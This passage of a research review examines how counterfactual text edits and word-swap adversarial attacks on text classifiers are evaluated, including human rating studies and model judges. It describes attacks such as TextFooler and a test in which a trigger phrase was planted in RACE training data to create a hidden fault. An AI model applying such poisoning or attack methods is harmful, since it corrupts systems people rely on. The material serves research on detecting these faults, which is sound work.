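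The comparison doesn't show whether readers would give MiCE's edited reviews the new label. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, tested this with a modified MiCE that had a smaller editor and a different explained model. A separate sentiment classifier gave the target label to 72.1 percent of MiCE's edited IMDb reviews and to 93.4 percent of those edited by people. When they dropped the search for small edits and always blanked out half of the tokens, MiCE's share rose to 83.2 percent, but the normalised edit distance rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Searching for the smallest edit that flips the label apparently favours edits that work on the explained model but less reliably on anything else.

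Perplexity under GPT-2 also rose, from 76.7 to 89.9, so the larger edits were less fluent by this measure. T5's own grades showed the opposite pattern.

People rated 50 of the reviews from the version that blanks out half the tokens. On a five-point scale for how clearly the text supported the new label, MiCE's edits averaged 2.76 and human edits 4.60. For naturalness, the averages were 2.29 and 4.36. I would not apply these ratings to the original MiCE, because there were only two raters and this version did not check its edits against the explained model.

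### Debugging a wrong answer

Ross and colleagues propose two uses for the edits, and the first is to find out why a model made an error. In one RACE passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. Back on the ground, a shaken Mark thanks George for "those two trips", then explains to a puzzled George that it was his first and his last. The question is how often Mark went up in the plane. The model answered "twice", but the correct answer is "only once".

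MiCE's edit changed "trips" to "tricks" and made Mark mention only a first time. The model then answered "only once". The edit shows a developer that the last few sentences led to the error, and Ross and colleagues suggest checking whether the model has trouble with non-literal language. That is a reasonable guess, but the model may also have matched "two trips" to "twice" without processing the joke. The edit changed both passages at once, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also replaced "answered" with "said", which probably had no effect.

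Mark flew only once in each version of the story, so the correct label stayed the same and the flip corrected the model's mistake. The flip rate counts this edit the same as one that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### Uncovering dataset artifacts

The second use is to find dataset artifacts, surface cues that correlate with a label in the training data. One IMDb review praises a war film's "outstanding acting abilities", calls it fun and ends with a 7/10 rating. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and kept the praise, and the model being explained switched its prediction from positive to negative.

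To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5 percent of a review. For each token, they compared how often the edits removed or inserted it with how common it was in the original reviews. If a token made up 0.01 percent of the original text and 0.5 percent of the insertions, for instance, its ratio would be 50. These tokens had the highest ratios:

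| Target label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty are numbers. The makers of the IMDb dataset labelled reviews by their ratings, counting 7 or more out of 10 as positive and 4 or less as negative, so a rating left in the text reveals the label. People use ratings too, but it is a mistake to give a number more weight than a whole paragraph of praise, as the model did. It is unclear how often the model does this, because the 902 edits are the smallest 18 percent and the most likely to depend on a single cue.

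Ross and colleagues also tested MiCE on a model with a known fault. They put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10 percent of the RACE training data, then trained a new model on the modified training set. The new model scored 84 percent on the test set, the same as the old one, so the fault could not be detected from accuracy. But 17.2 percent of MiCE's edits for the new model contained the phrase.

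In one of them, the passage states that all four of a man's children went to a certain university, and the model correctly answered "All". MiCE added that it was interesting to note that three of them had got good marks there, and the model switched to "Three". A method that highlights important words in the original text could not have found this fault, because the phrase wasn't there. This is the best evidence in the paper that flips reveal how a model works, since the researchers had planted the fault themselves. The phrase appeared in about one edit in six, and a developer who didn't know about it would still have to notice it.

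### Should the score include the correct label?

The film review with the altered rating accurately shows how the explained model behaves, and is also evidence of a fault in it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples in a way that allows for both. Only adversarial examples have to be misclassified, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The altered review changes one word, the smallest possible edit, so it meets both definitions if careful readers still call it positive.

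This edit would fail under a score that also required the correct label to change. The search would have to continue until it had replaced "outstanding" and "fun" as well, and the result would suggest that the model had used the reviewer's opinions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the general case against such scores. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and they want researchers to test this separately from whether people find the explanation convincing. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels, because we need to explain wrong predictions as much as right ones, and because correct labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on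 one to decide how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

I find this convincing, but a flip alone doesn't make an edit a faithful explanation, because it shows only that all the changes together were enough to flip the answer. The average IMDb edit changes about 40 words in a 230-word review, and some of those changes may have as little effect as the one from "answered" to "said". Freiesleben warns that an unnecessary change looks like a cause to the person who receives the explanation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes too much computation to guarantee that no part of an edit would have been enough by itself. An edit's size therefore matters when judging its faithfulness, but whether it changes the correct label doesn't.

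The correct label does matter to people who read an edit as advice about the world. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes a model that predicts a car's insurance risk. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, so the model associates minivans with low risk. A customer's prediction would improve if their car were a minivan. But buying a minivan doesn't make anybody a safer driver, and once enough customers had bought one, a retrained model would stop predicting lower risk for minivans.

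König and colleagues conclude that auditors and customers need different explanations. Auditors should see every change that alters the model's answer, including those that don't improve the real outcome, while advice to customers should be limited to changes that do both. Identifying those changes requires knowing what causes the outcome, which is difficult. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods typically still aim only to change the prediction. Text classification is easier in this respect because a reader can read the edited review and judge whether its label should have changed.

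Training data needs the same check. Ross and colleagues themselves warn that adding MiCE's edits to it carelessly could reinforce the artifacts they expose.

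## Word-swap attacks judged again by people

Adversarial attacks are programs that look for edits like B in the worked example, which change the model's answer but not the correct label. Many do this by swapping words for supposed synonyms. Their developers report a success rate, which is the share of texts for which the program finds a flip, and often rely on a similarity score to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If it has, the model's new answer may be correct, and the flip is not evidence of a fault. Since 2020, several groups have shown such texts to people to check whether the meaning stayed the same.

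### What readers made of the swaps

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful edits for each attack on each dataset and had ten crowd workers compare each edit with its original. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an edit needed an average of 4 to pass. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half of TextFooler's edits and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's increased the number of errors that a grammar checker found.

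*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported much higher ratings. Judges rated each edited text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains the higher ratings, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things. The film-review edits in the earlier study also targeted a different classifier, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

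Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched people's judgments. TextFooler accepted a replacement word if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original word's was at least 0.5. Workers' ratings supported a minimum of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole passages. With these thresholds and a grammar check in place, TextFooler rarely succeeded against the same BERT classifiers:

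| Test texts | Meaning kept (1–5), before | Meaning kept, after | Attack success before, % | Attack success after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

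The grammar check contributed little to the fall, since removing it raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Most of the earlier successes had depended on swaps that people would not accept. Some real faults remained, though. One classifier changed its prediction from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", even though the sentence was still clearly negative.

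### Changed meaning and changed labels

The workers in that study judged meaning, but the four-outcome grid depends on the correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about both. Their 378 participants read texts of up to 50 words from three sets of film and service reviews, edited by nine attacks. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five edited texts mixed with five unrelated originals and labelled each one positive or negative without knowing which had been edited. Participants saw edited texts next to their originals only in a later part.

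Participants gave 71.86 percent of the edited texts the original's correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.14 percent in a different class. That overstates the effect of the edits, because participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22 percent of the untouched originals. If they misread edited texts equally often, a reversal of sentiment in about 22 percent of them would explain the result:

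(88.78 − 71.86) / (88.78 − 11.22) = 0.22

The edits may also have reversed fewer texts and made more of them too muddled to label. Participants rated the clarity of the edited texts at 2.60 on a four-point scale, against 3.44 for the originals.

Readers' accuracy varied widely between attacks. For four of the nine attacks, it was statistically indistinguishable from their accuracy on the originals, while for two others it was close to guessing. Four of the nine attacks also appear in *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), in which crowd workers rated individual word swaps from 1 to 7 for whether they preserved the meaning of the surrounding text.

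| Attack | Readers give the original's correct label, % | Readers suspect a computer altered the text, % | Swaps that keep the meaning (rated above 5 of 7), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 24 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 7 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 3 |
| None (original texts) | 88.8 | 21.4 | |

BAE made the smallest edits to IMDb reviews in the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, with a semantic similarity of 0.99. On Dyrmishi and colleagues' shorter texts, readers were barely better than chance at recovering the original label after BAE's edits. BAE's texts also aroused the least suspicion of the four attacks. BAE replaces words with ones a language model suggests for the same position, but Hauser and colleagues point out that a word can fit its context without meaning the same as the word it replaced.

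TextFooler shows the reverse. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4 percent of its successful edits preserve the meaning, yet readers still gave 85.9 percent of its texts the original label. The low estimate comes partly from how they calculate it. They call an edited text valid only if every swap in it is valid, so if q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of edits with i swaps, the estimate is

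share valid = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With q at 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24 percent chance of passing, a text with two has 5.8 percent and a text with three has 1.4 percent. The formula treats swaps as independent, although a reader may accept a second odd word more or less easily after the first. The gap exists mainly because a swap can ruin a phrase without changing the verdict. When TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", the phrase stopped making sense but remained a compliment. The estimate of 96 to 99 percent failures across the four attacks is therefore evidence about meaning and doesn't show what share of edits changed the correct label.

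Taking replacements from a dictionary does not prevent bad swaps, because most words have several senses. The PWWS attack takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 PWWS swaps in news articles and found that only 20.2 percent used a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75.4 percent used a synonym for another sense. For example, "commend" would be a reasonable replacement for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is a synonym for the sense used when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

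The problem also occurs with texts other than reviews. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of adversarial texts for several language tasks, used human annotators to check the candidates that survived automatic filters. This check removed around 30 to 40 percent because the annotators did not agree sufficiently on a label, and around 20 to 30 percent because the label had changed.

Keeping edits small would not have solved this. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether readers gave the original label, although more alterations made a text less clear and more suspicious.

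### One similarity score with two uses

Researchers who attack classifiers and researchers who explain them often report the same semantic similarity score, and they take it to mean different things. In the definition that Hauser and colleagues give, an adversarial example has to satisfy two conditions:

sim(x, x′) ≥ t and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The threshold t is meant to guarantee that the correct label has not changed. Kalyvas and colleagues also count a changed prediction as success, and they use semantic similarity as one measure of how much of the original text an edit preserves. An edit that has a similarity of 0.98 and flips the model's prediction is therefore both a good attack and, by their measures, a good counterfactual. The attacker assumes that the correct label stayed the same, while someone who wants a counterfactual in the stricter sense hopes that it changed, but the similarity score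 is the same in both cases.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example that, though limited to one sentence and one encoder, is enough to show that a high similarity score does not guarantee an unchanged label. The original is a long sentence announcing that additional funding may be available for grants to Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless edit also accepts the negation, and a threshold of 0.97 accepts only the negation.

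Part of the reason is that the score was designed around the usual definition of semantic similarity, which, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. A text and its negation share a topic, as do two sentences that differ only in a pair of opposites, such as "dull" and "sharp", which appear in similar contexts. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) report that raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites apart when they grouped Turkish synonyms. They trained a separate classifier specifically to distinguish synonyms, opposites and merely related words, and it reached a score of 90 percent.

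Similarity scores are still somewhat informative, since Hauser and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the scores and the chance that workers would accept a swap. But they also found acceptable swaps below the thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for passages, so the low success rates after Morris and colleagues' changes probably understate the number of genuine faults. The passage threshold had little effect by itself. When Morris and colleagues dropped the word threshold but kept the passage threshold, the attack's success rate rose back to between 53 and 87 percent.

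For edits meant to change the correct label, a high similarity score can be a sign of failure. Wang and colleagues give an example of using a language model to turn a neutral sentence pair into a contradiction. The premise describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis is "A man making designs in the dirt outside." The first attempt replaced "outside" with "outdoors", which kept the wording and meaning close to the original but changed neither the prediction nor the correct label. The second had the man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, which is much further from the original, and the classifier predicted "contradiction".

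### Is an adversarial text a counterfactual?

Calling "Skip the films" an attack suggests that the edit exposes an error, while calling it a counterfactual suggests that it explains the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish attacks from counterfactuals.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the correct label to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Both are small, fluent edits that change the model's prediction, but a counterfactual must have a different correct label from the original, while an adversarial example must have the same one. The survey illustrates this with made-up predictions for a review that praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Changing "best" to "finest" gives an adversarial example if the model's answer flips, and changing the phrase to "worst and least unpredictable" gives a counterfactual. These are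 the two cells in the top row of the grid. But the survey also lists MiCE as a counterfactual method, and MiCE checks only the model's answer. If readers still called the review positive after MiCE changed its rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and kept all the praise, that edit would be an adversarial example by the survey's definition.

Nguyen and colleagues treat the whole top row as counterfactuals because they require only a different prediction with minimal changes. This lets them compare attacks with explanation methods in one benchmark, but it also means their flip rate mixes edits like A with edits like B. They included one recent attack because its developers had also tried to make the edited text natural and close in meaning to the original.

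Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, since both minimise d(x, x′) subject to a changed prediction. They then ask why counterfactual explanations seem to explain a decision while adversarial examples only baffle people, and dispute two answers from an influential 2018 paper on counterfactual explanations by Wachter and colleagues. To the first answer, that attacks use the wrong distance and spread tiny changes over many features, they reply that some attacks change a single, visible pixel and are no more enlightening. To the second, that adversarial images are not possible in the real world, they reply that such images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed.

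Browne and Swift answer that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" is an explanation because people know what income is. Race or gender would also be an explanation, even though it would discredit the decision, but the redness of one pixel would not. By this standard, B is an explanation, because "plot" and "storyline" are ordinary words. "Skip the films" is a harder case for their account, because every reader understands what changed but nobody can see why a plural should turn a bad review into a good one. Meaningful features therefore seem necessary for this kind of explanation but not sufficient.

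Freiesleben rejects the claim that the two are the same object, because a perfect classifier, which nothing could fool, would still have counterfactuals. His formal definitions are:

- x′ is a counterfactual if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and no other such input is closer to x.
- x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε, and f(x′) is not the correct label of x′.

An adversarial example only has to be within a limit ε that the attacker chooses, while a counterfactual has to be the closest edit that flips the model's prediction. Taken literally, this makes B the only counterfactual in the worked example and also an adversarial example, which is an awkward result.

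Freiesleben's condition also requires the model to be wrong about the edited text, whereas the survey's requires the correct label to stay the same. With two labels, these requirements are equivalent only if the model was right about the original text. The table assumes two labels and, for Freiesleben, that each edit is within ε and is the closest one that changes the model's prediction.

| Edit that flips the model | *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* | Nguyen and colleagues | Freiesleben |
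|---|---|---|---|
| Model right before, correct label changes | counterfactual | counterfactual | counterfactual |
| Model right before, correct label stays | adversarial | counterfactual | both |
| Model wrong before, correct label stays | adversarial | counterfactual | counterfactual |
| Model wrong before, correct label changes | counterfactual | counterfactual | both |

An edit that corrects the model's mistake, as in MiCE's debugging example, belongs in the third row. Freiesleben's definition works better here, because it would be odd to call that edit an attack. His definition also excludes texts without a correct label, which may include many of the texts BAE produced.

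Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the algorithms instead of the definitions. They study tables of numbers, such as loan applications, and approximate the model near x by a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary at 0. The shortest way to a target score s is to move in the direction of the weights:

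change = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

If w is (3, 4) and the score is −10, the change needed to reach 0 is 10/25 times (3, 4), or (1.2, 1.6). Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method produces this change when set to stop exactly at the boundary, and so does DeepFool, an attack developed for image classifiers. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare a counterfactual method with an attack, both of which use a generative model to find realistic inputs. They show that the two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every feature. Requiring realistic inputs therefore doesn't distinguish attacks from explanations either.

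These formulas don't include the correct label, so the proof applies equally to both cells in the top row of the grid. It also doesn't apply directly to text, because a word can't be changed by an arbitrary amount, such as 1.2 units from "dull".

The dispute is still open. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben's misclassification condition and treats counterfactuals with sufficiently small changes as adversarial examples. That may be reasonable for images, where a small enough change is invisible, but in text, inserting one "not" would count as adversarial even though it reverses the correct label.

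Some of the disagreement comes from the examples each side has in mind. Browne and Swift observe that when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, there is no independent correct answer to check the model against. The grid then has no columns and records only the model's answer. A film review does have a correct label, at least when readers agree on it, so the choice of name matters less than recording both outcomes. B is evidence of a fault in the model, and readers will miss that fault if B is discarded because it isn't a "real" counterfactual or reported only as a flip.

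### A second classifier as a stand-in for readers

Recording the correct label for thousands of edits requires many readers, so researchers have looked for a check that takes less human labor. One proposal comes from work on images. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested common measures on three editing methods and found that several of them give better scores to tiny, adversarial-like changes. In one example, the goal was to turn a handwritten seven into a nine. The edit that still looked like a seven had a distance score about ten times better than the one that looked like a nine.

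They proposed training another classifier, the oracle o, and counting how often it agrees with the explained model f about the edited images C:

oracle score = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(c) = o(c)]

The idea is that a tiny adversarial change exploits quirks of one model and will not work on another, while a real change of content should convince both. For photographs of faces edited to add or remove makeup, the results were:

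| Editing method | Explained model flips, % | Distance from original | Oracle score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest change | 96.1 | 147 | 82.8 |
| Search guided by typical images of the target class | 81.1 | 344 | 32.8 |
| Generative model | 99.3 | 684 | 89.9 |

Ranking the methods by distance alone would put the generative model last, although its edits were the most realistic. The methods did not all explain the same classifier, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about the methods.

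The formula can count a failed edit as a success. Suppose the oracle in the worked example always gives the correct label. Among the three edits that flip the model, it agrees with the model on A and C, for a score of 2/3. Now add D, on which the model and oracle disagree, and the failed edit "the acting is very flat", which both label negative. The score over all five edits is 3/5, because agreement on the failed edit counts as a success. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoid this by scoring only edits that flip the model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds a separate measure, the share of edits to which the oracle gives the target label. In the example, that is also 3/5, but it counts A, C and D, even though D did not flip the explained model.

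An oracle score also depends on the oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same edited digits and retrained the classifiers used for scoring, the smallest-change method's score dropped from 73.4 to 48.3 percent. The generative model stayed in first place, scoring above 90 percent both times. Rankings may be more reliable than the percentages. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which six independently trained classifiers rescored every edited X-ray. The classifiers differed considerably in quality but ranked the editing methods almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.949, where 1 is perfect agreement.

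Several classifiers can agree and still be wrong. The 2023 image study used a committee of classifiers trained on the same data as the explained model, and called the result a cheap but imperfect proxy for human judgment. For text, a second classifier trained on the IMDb reviews could learn the same shortcut from ratings to labels and might then treat MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 as a real change of sentiment.

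## Ninety readers against model judges: did the correct label change?

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues test how well models stand in for readers by having readers and a range of judge models label the same edits, all written by one language model. The edits were meant for training data, so the experiment has no model to explain.

### The edits and the readers

Four models from 2024 wrote the edits: Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. Each used two prompting methods from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In FIZLE, the model picks out the key words and then uses them to write the counterfactual. In FLARE, the model names the underlying features of the text, finds the words tied to them, and changes those words. The original texts came from AG News (news items on world affairs, sports, business or science and technology), SST2 (positive and negative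 sentences from film reviews) and the SNLI sentence pairs.

Four generators, two methods and three datasets make 24 sets of edits. Ninety native English speakers labelled 45 edits from each set, choosing from the dataset's labels. Two people read each edit, and if they disagreed, the researchers picked one of their labels. The readers' flip rate is the share of the 45 edits whose final label differs from the original text's correct label.

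The reported numbers are not quite consistent. Ninety readers labelling 15 texts each would produce 1,350 labels, but labelling 1,080 edits twice would take 2,160. Either some readers labelled more than one batch or some edits had only one reader.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

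Here p₀ is the share of texts on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two readers each call half of the film sentences positive, pₑ is 0.5, and agreement on 77.5 percent of the sentences gives a kappa of (0.775 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.55.

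The study's kappa for agreement between readers was 0.55 over all three datasets. With four equally common news topics, that kappa would mean agreement on 66 percent of texts. Two readers therefore probably disagreed on roughly a fifth to a third of the edits. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to edits that don't fully change the text to fit the new label.

### How a judge can be related to the generator

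Researchers often let the model that wrote the edits also check them, which raises the worry that it will approve its own work. Wang and colleagues sorted their 15 judge models by how each is related to the generator:

- **Same model:** the generator labels its own edits.
- **Same family:** for example, Qwen2.5-72B labels edits by Qwen2.5-14B.
- **Distilled:** the judge has the generator's size and architecture, but its developers trained it further on text from a stronger outside model, here DeepSeek-R1.
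- **Independent, fine-tuned:** BERT or RoBERTa, trained on the dataset in question.
- **Independent, not fine-tuned:** a language model from another family, such as Phi-4 or Mistral-Large, prompted for a label without any examples.

Verdicts can differ widely, as they did for the edits that Qwen2.5-14B wrote with FIZLE. The table shows how many of the 45 edits changed the label according to each judge, calculated from the published percentages.

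| Who decided | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 38 | 26 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (same model) | 26 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 31 | 44 | 36 |
| BERT (independent, fine-tuned) | 12 | 39 | 33 |
| Phi-4 (independent, not fine-tuned) | 32 | 42 | 39 |
| Mistral-Large (independent, not fine-tuned) | 28 | 42 | 37 |

All five models found fewer changes of the correct label than the readers did on news (AG News) and sentence pairs (SNLI), and many more on film reviews (SST2). Each dataset has 56 comparisons between a judge and the readers. The judge's flip rate was lower than the readers' in 51 of them on AG News and in all 56 on SNLI, and higher in 53 on SST2.

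The paper also has a table of differences, which are readers minus judge, although the text describes them as judge minus readers. For example, the entry of 15.36 for Llama 3 8B on AG News is the readers' 75.56 minus the judge's 60.20.

### Which judges came closest

Wang and colleagues compared the relations in three ways. They ranked the judges on each set by how close their flip rates were to the readers'. For each relation, they counted how often its judges were closest and how often they were furthest, then averaged the ratio of the two counts over the datasets. They also computed the correlation between the judges' flip rates and the readers'.

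| Relation | Average rank (lower is better) | Closest-to-furthest ratio | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, not fine-tuned | 4.15 | 3.5 | 0.47 |
| Distilled | 5.58 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Independent, fine-tuned | 5.86 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

They conclude that an independent judge without fine-tuning is the most reliable choice. The ratio exaggerates that judge's lead because it counts only the winner and the loser on each set, not the margin. The ratio is also unstable. The values were 2.17 and 0.54 in an earlier version of the paper, which had a fifth generator, and are 3.5 and 0.23 in the later one.

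The published flip rates are less dramatic when averaged over all eight sets in each dataset. The last column shows the average absolute difference from the readers' flip rate, in percentage points.

| Who decided | AG News, % | SST2, % | SNLI, % | Average distance from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 73.9 | 58.3 | 100.0 | |
| Same model | 47.8 | 85.9 | 70.3 | 27.8 |
| Same family | 51.8 | 85.8 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
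| Distilled | 48.8 | 86.7 | 64.7 | 29.6 |
| Independent, fine-tuned | 29.1 | 80.8 | 67.0 | 33.5 |
| Independent, not fine-tuned | 49.0 | 82.3 | 70.7 | 26.6 |

By this measure, judges from the generator's own family did as well as independent ones, and a generator judging its own edits was only about a point worse. There is little sign that models favour their own work. The flip rates they gave their own edits were slightly lower than the independent judges' on two datasets and 3.6 points higher on the third. The clearest result is that the fine-tuned judges did poorly, but this comes mostly from AG News. On the other two datasets, they were off by 27.9 points on average, about the same as the other judges.

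Four of the 24 comparisons behind these averages are less exact than the others. For the Llama models with FIZLE, most of the judges' rates on AG News and SST2 don't correspond to whole numbers out of 45 and seem to come from a larger set of edits.

Wang and colleagues found that even the best judge differed from the readers by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Using Mistral-Large throughout would have given a gap of 26.1 points, and choosing the closest judge for each set with hindsight would still have left a gap of 19.5. A majority vote of all the judges did not reliably help, because voting cancels errors only when they are in different directions, and nearly all the errors on each dataset were in the same direction.

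A constant error matters less if it doesn't change how the methods compare, as was nearly the case in the chest X-ray study, where six classifiers ranked the editing methods almost identically. Here the judges agreed with one another about the methods but not with the readers. On AG News, all seven judges that labelled each set gave FIZLE a higher average flip rate than FLARE. The judges' overall averages were 54 percent for FIZLE and 33 percent for FLARE, while the readers' were 72 and 76 percent. A researcher who relied on any of these judges would have reported a large advantage for FIZLE that was absent from the readers' labels.

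Matching flip rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. On the news items that Qwen2.5-32B edited with FIZLE, Qwen2.5-72B and the readers each counted label changes in 28 of 45 edits, a perfect score by all of these measures. But the two sets of 28 could have as few as 11 edits in common, in which case the judge and the readers would agree on only 11 of the 45 edits. Training data needs a label for each edit, so the judge has to match the readers on individual edits, and comparing rates can't show whether it does.

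### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor judge

BERT and RoBERTa classified ordinary AG News items best, with F1 scores (close to accuracy on a balanced dataset) of about 95 percent, compared with about 80 percent for Phi-4 and Mistral-Large. But BERT and RoBERTa detected a change of topic in only 29 percent of the edits, while readers found one in 74 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that data contamination may be responsible, since the fine-tuned judges had already trained on the dataset. The experiments with human-written edits suggest a more specific mechanism. In an ordinary sports report, the team names, the score and the verbs all indicate the same topic, so a classifier can score well by relying on any of them. An edit changes some of these cues and leaves the rest. Accuracy on ordinary reports doesn't test how a classifier weighs conflicting cues. A classifier that has learned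 to rely on the team names will keep predicting "sports" even when the rest of the sentence changes.

Part of the gap may arise because a judge's ordinary mistakes also count as flips. A judge that detected the same changes as BERT but mislabelled one text in five instead of one in twenty would have a flip rate on AG News of roughly 40 percent instead of 29. That increase is about half the difference between BERT and the independent judges without fine-tuning, whose flip rate is 49 percent. Where readers report more changes than any model does, an inaccurate judge will therefore appear to agree with them more closely than an accurate one.

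Judges also miss changes in tasks other than classification. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the researchers edited chatbot answers to make them start or stop satisfying a given criterion, and checked by hand that the pairs showed the contrast. Qwen2.5-7B then judged both versions. Of 493 pairs, its verdict changed as intended in 186, stayed the same in 219 and moved in the wrong direction in 88. The model is small and the task is harder than naming a news topic, but the intended direction was known for every pair, so readers' disagreements can't explain the failures.

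### How far to trust the readers

So far this report has treated the readers' labels as correct, but some of their results are hard to believe. On SNLI, they judged that all 360 edits, across every set, had changed the label. If each edit independently had even a 2 percent chance of keeping its label, that would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Generators and readers are seldom that consistent. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people disagreed with the dataset's label on 11 percent of unedited texts.

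The rule for settling disagreements may have raised the flip rate. When two readers chose different labels, at least one label differed from the original, so the researchers could always pick a changed label. If they preferred changed labels, that would push the rate towards 100 percent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule applied to film reviews, where the readers' flip rate was only 58 percent.

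Wang and colleagues explain the SNLI result by arguing that readers are easily swayed by inserted keywords, while language models interpret the whole text in light of their background knowledge. If they are right, some of the 22.78-point gap comes from cases where the readers were wrong and the model judges were right. That would also weaken the paper's conclusion that automatic labelling needs human oversight, because that conclusion assumes the readers were right.

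The film reviews raise the opposite doubt. With two labels, random guessing would give a flip rate of 50 percent, not far below the readers' 58 percent. Many of the edits may have failed, or many readers may have been careless. We can't tell which, because the readers labelled only edited texts and so have no error rate on unedited ones. The instructions may also have caused some confusion, because they described the task as a test of how well people simulate a model's behaviour from "explanations", then asked for the most appropriate label.

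The samples are too small to rank individual judges reliably on a single set. A rate of 26 out of 45 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and one edit moves it by 2.2 points. The overall pattern of too few changes on two datasets and too many on the third is reliable because it rests on hundreds of edits.

Some edits have no single correct label. Llama 3 70B tried to turn a baseball report into business news by inserting financial terms. In the edited text, the Arizona Diamondbacks and their pitcher Randy Johnson end "a nine-game losing streak in the stock market" by beating the New York Mets in the "National Exchange". A distilled judge's written reasoning first called this definitely a sports context, became less certain at the mention of the stock market, and ended with "business". Wang and colleagues suggest that readers might also disagree, because those who know Johnson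 may ignore the financial terms while others may rely on them.

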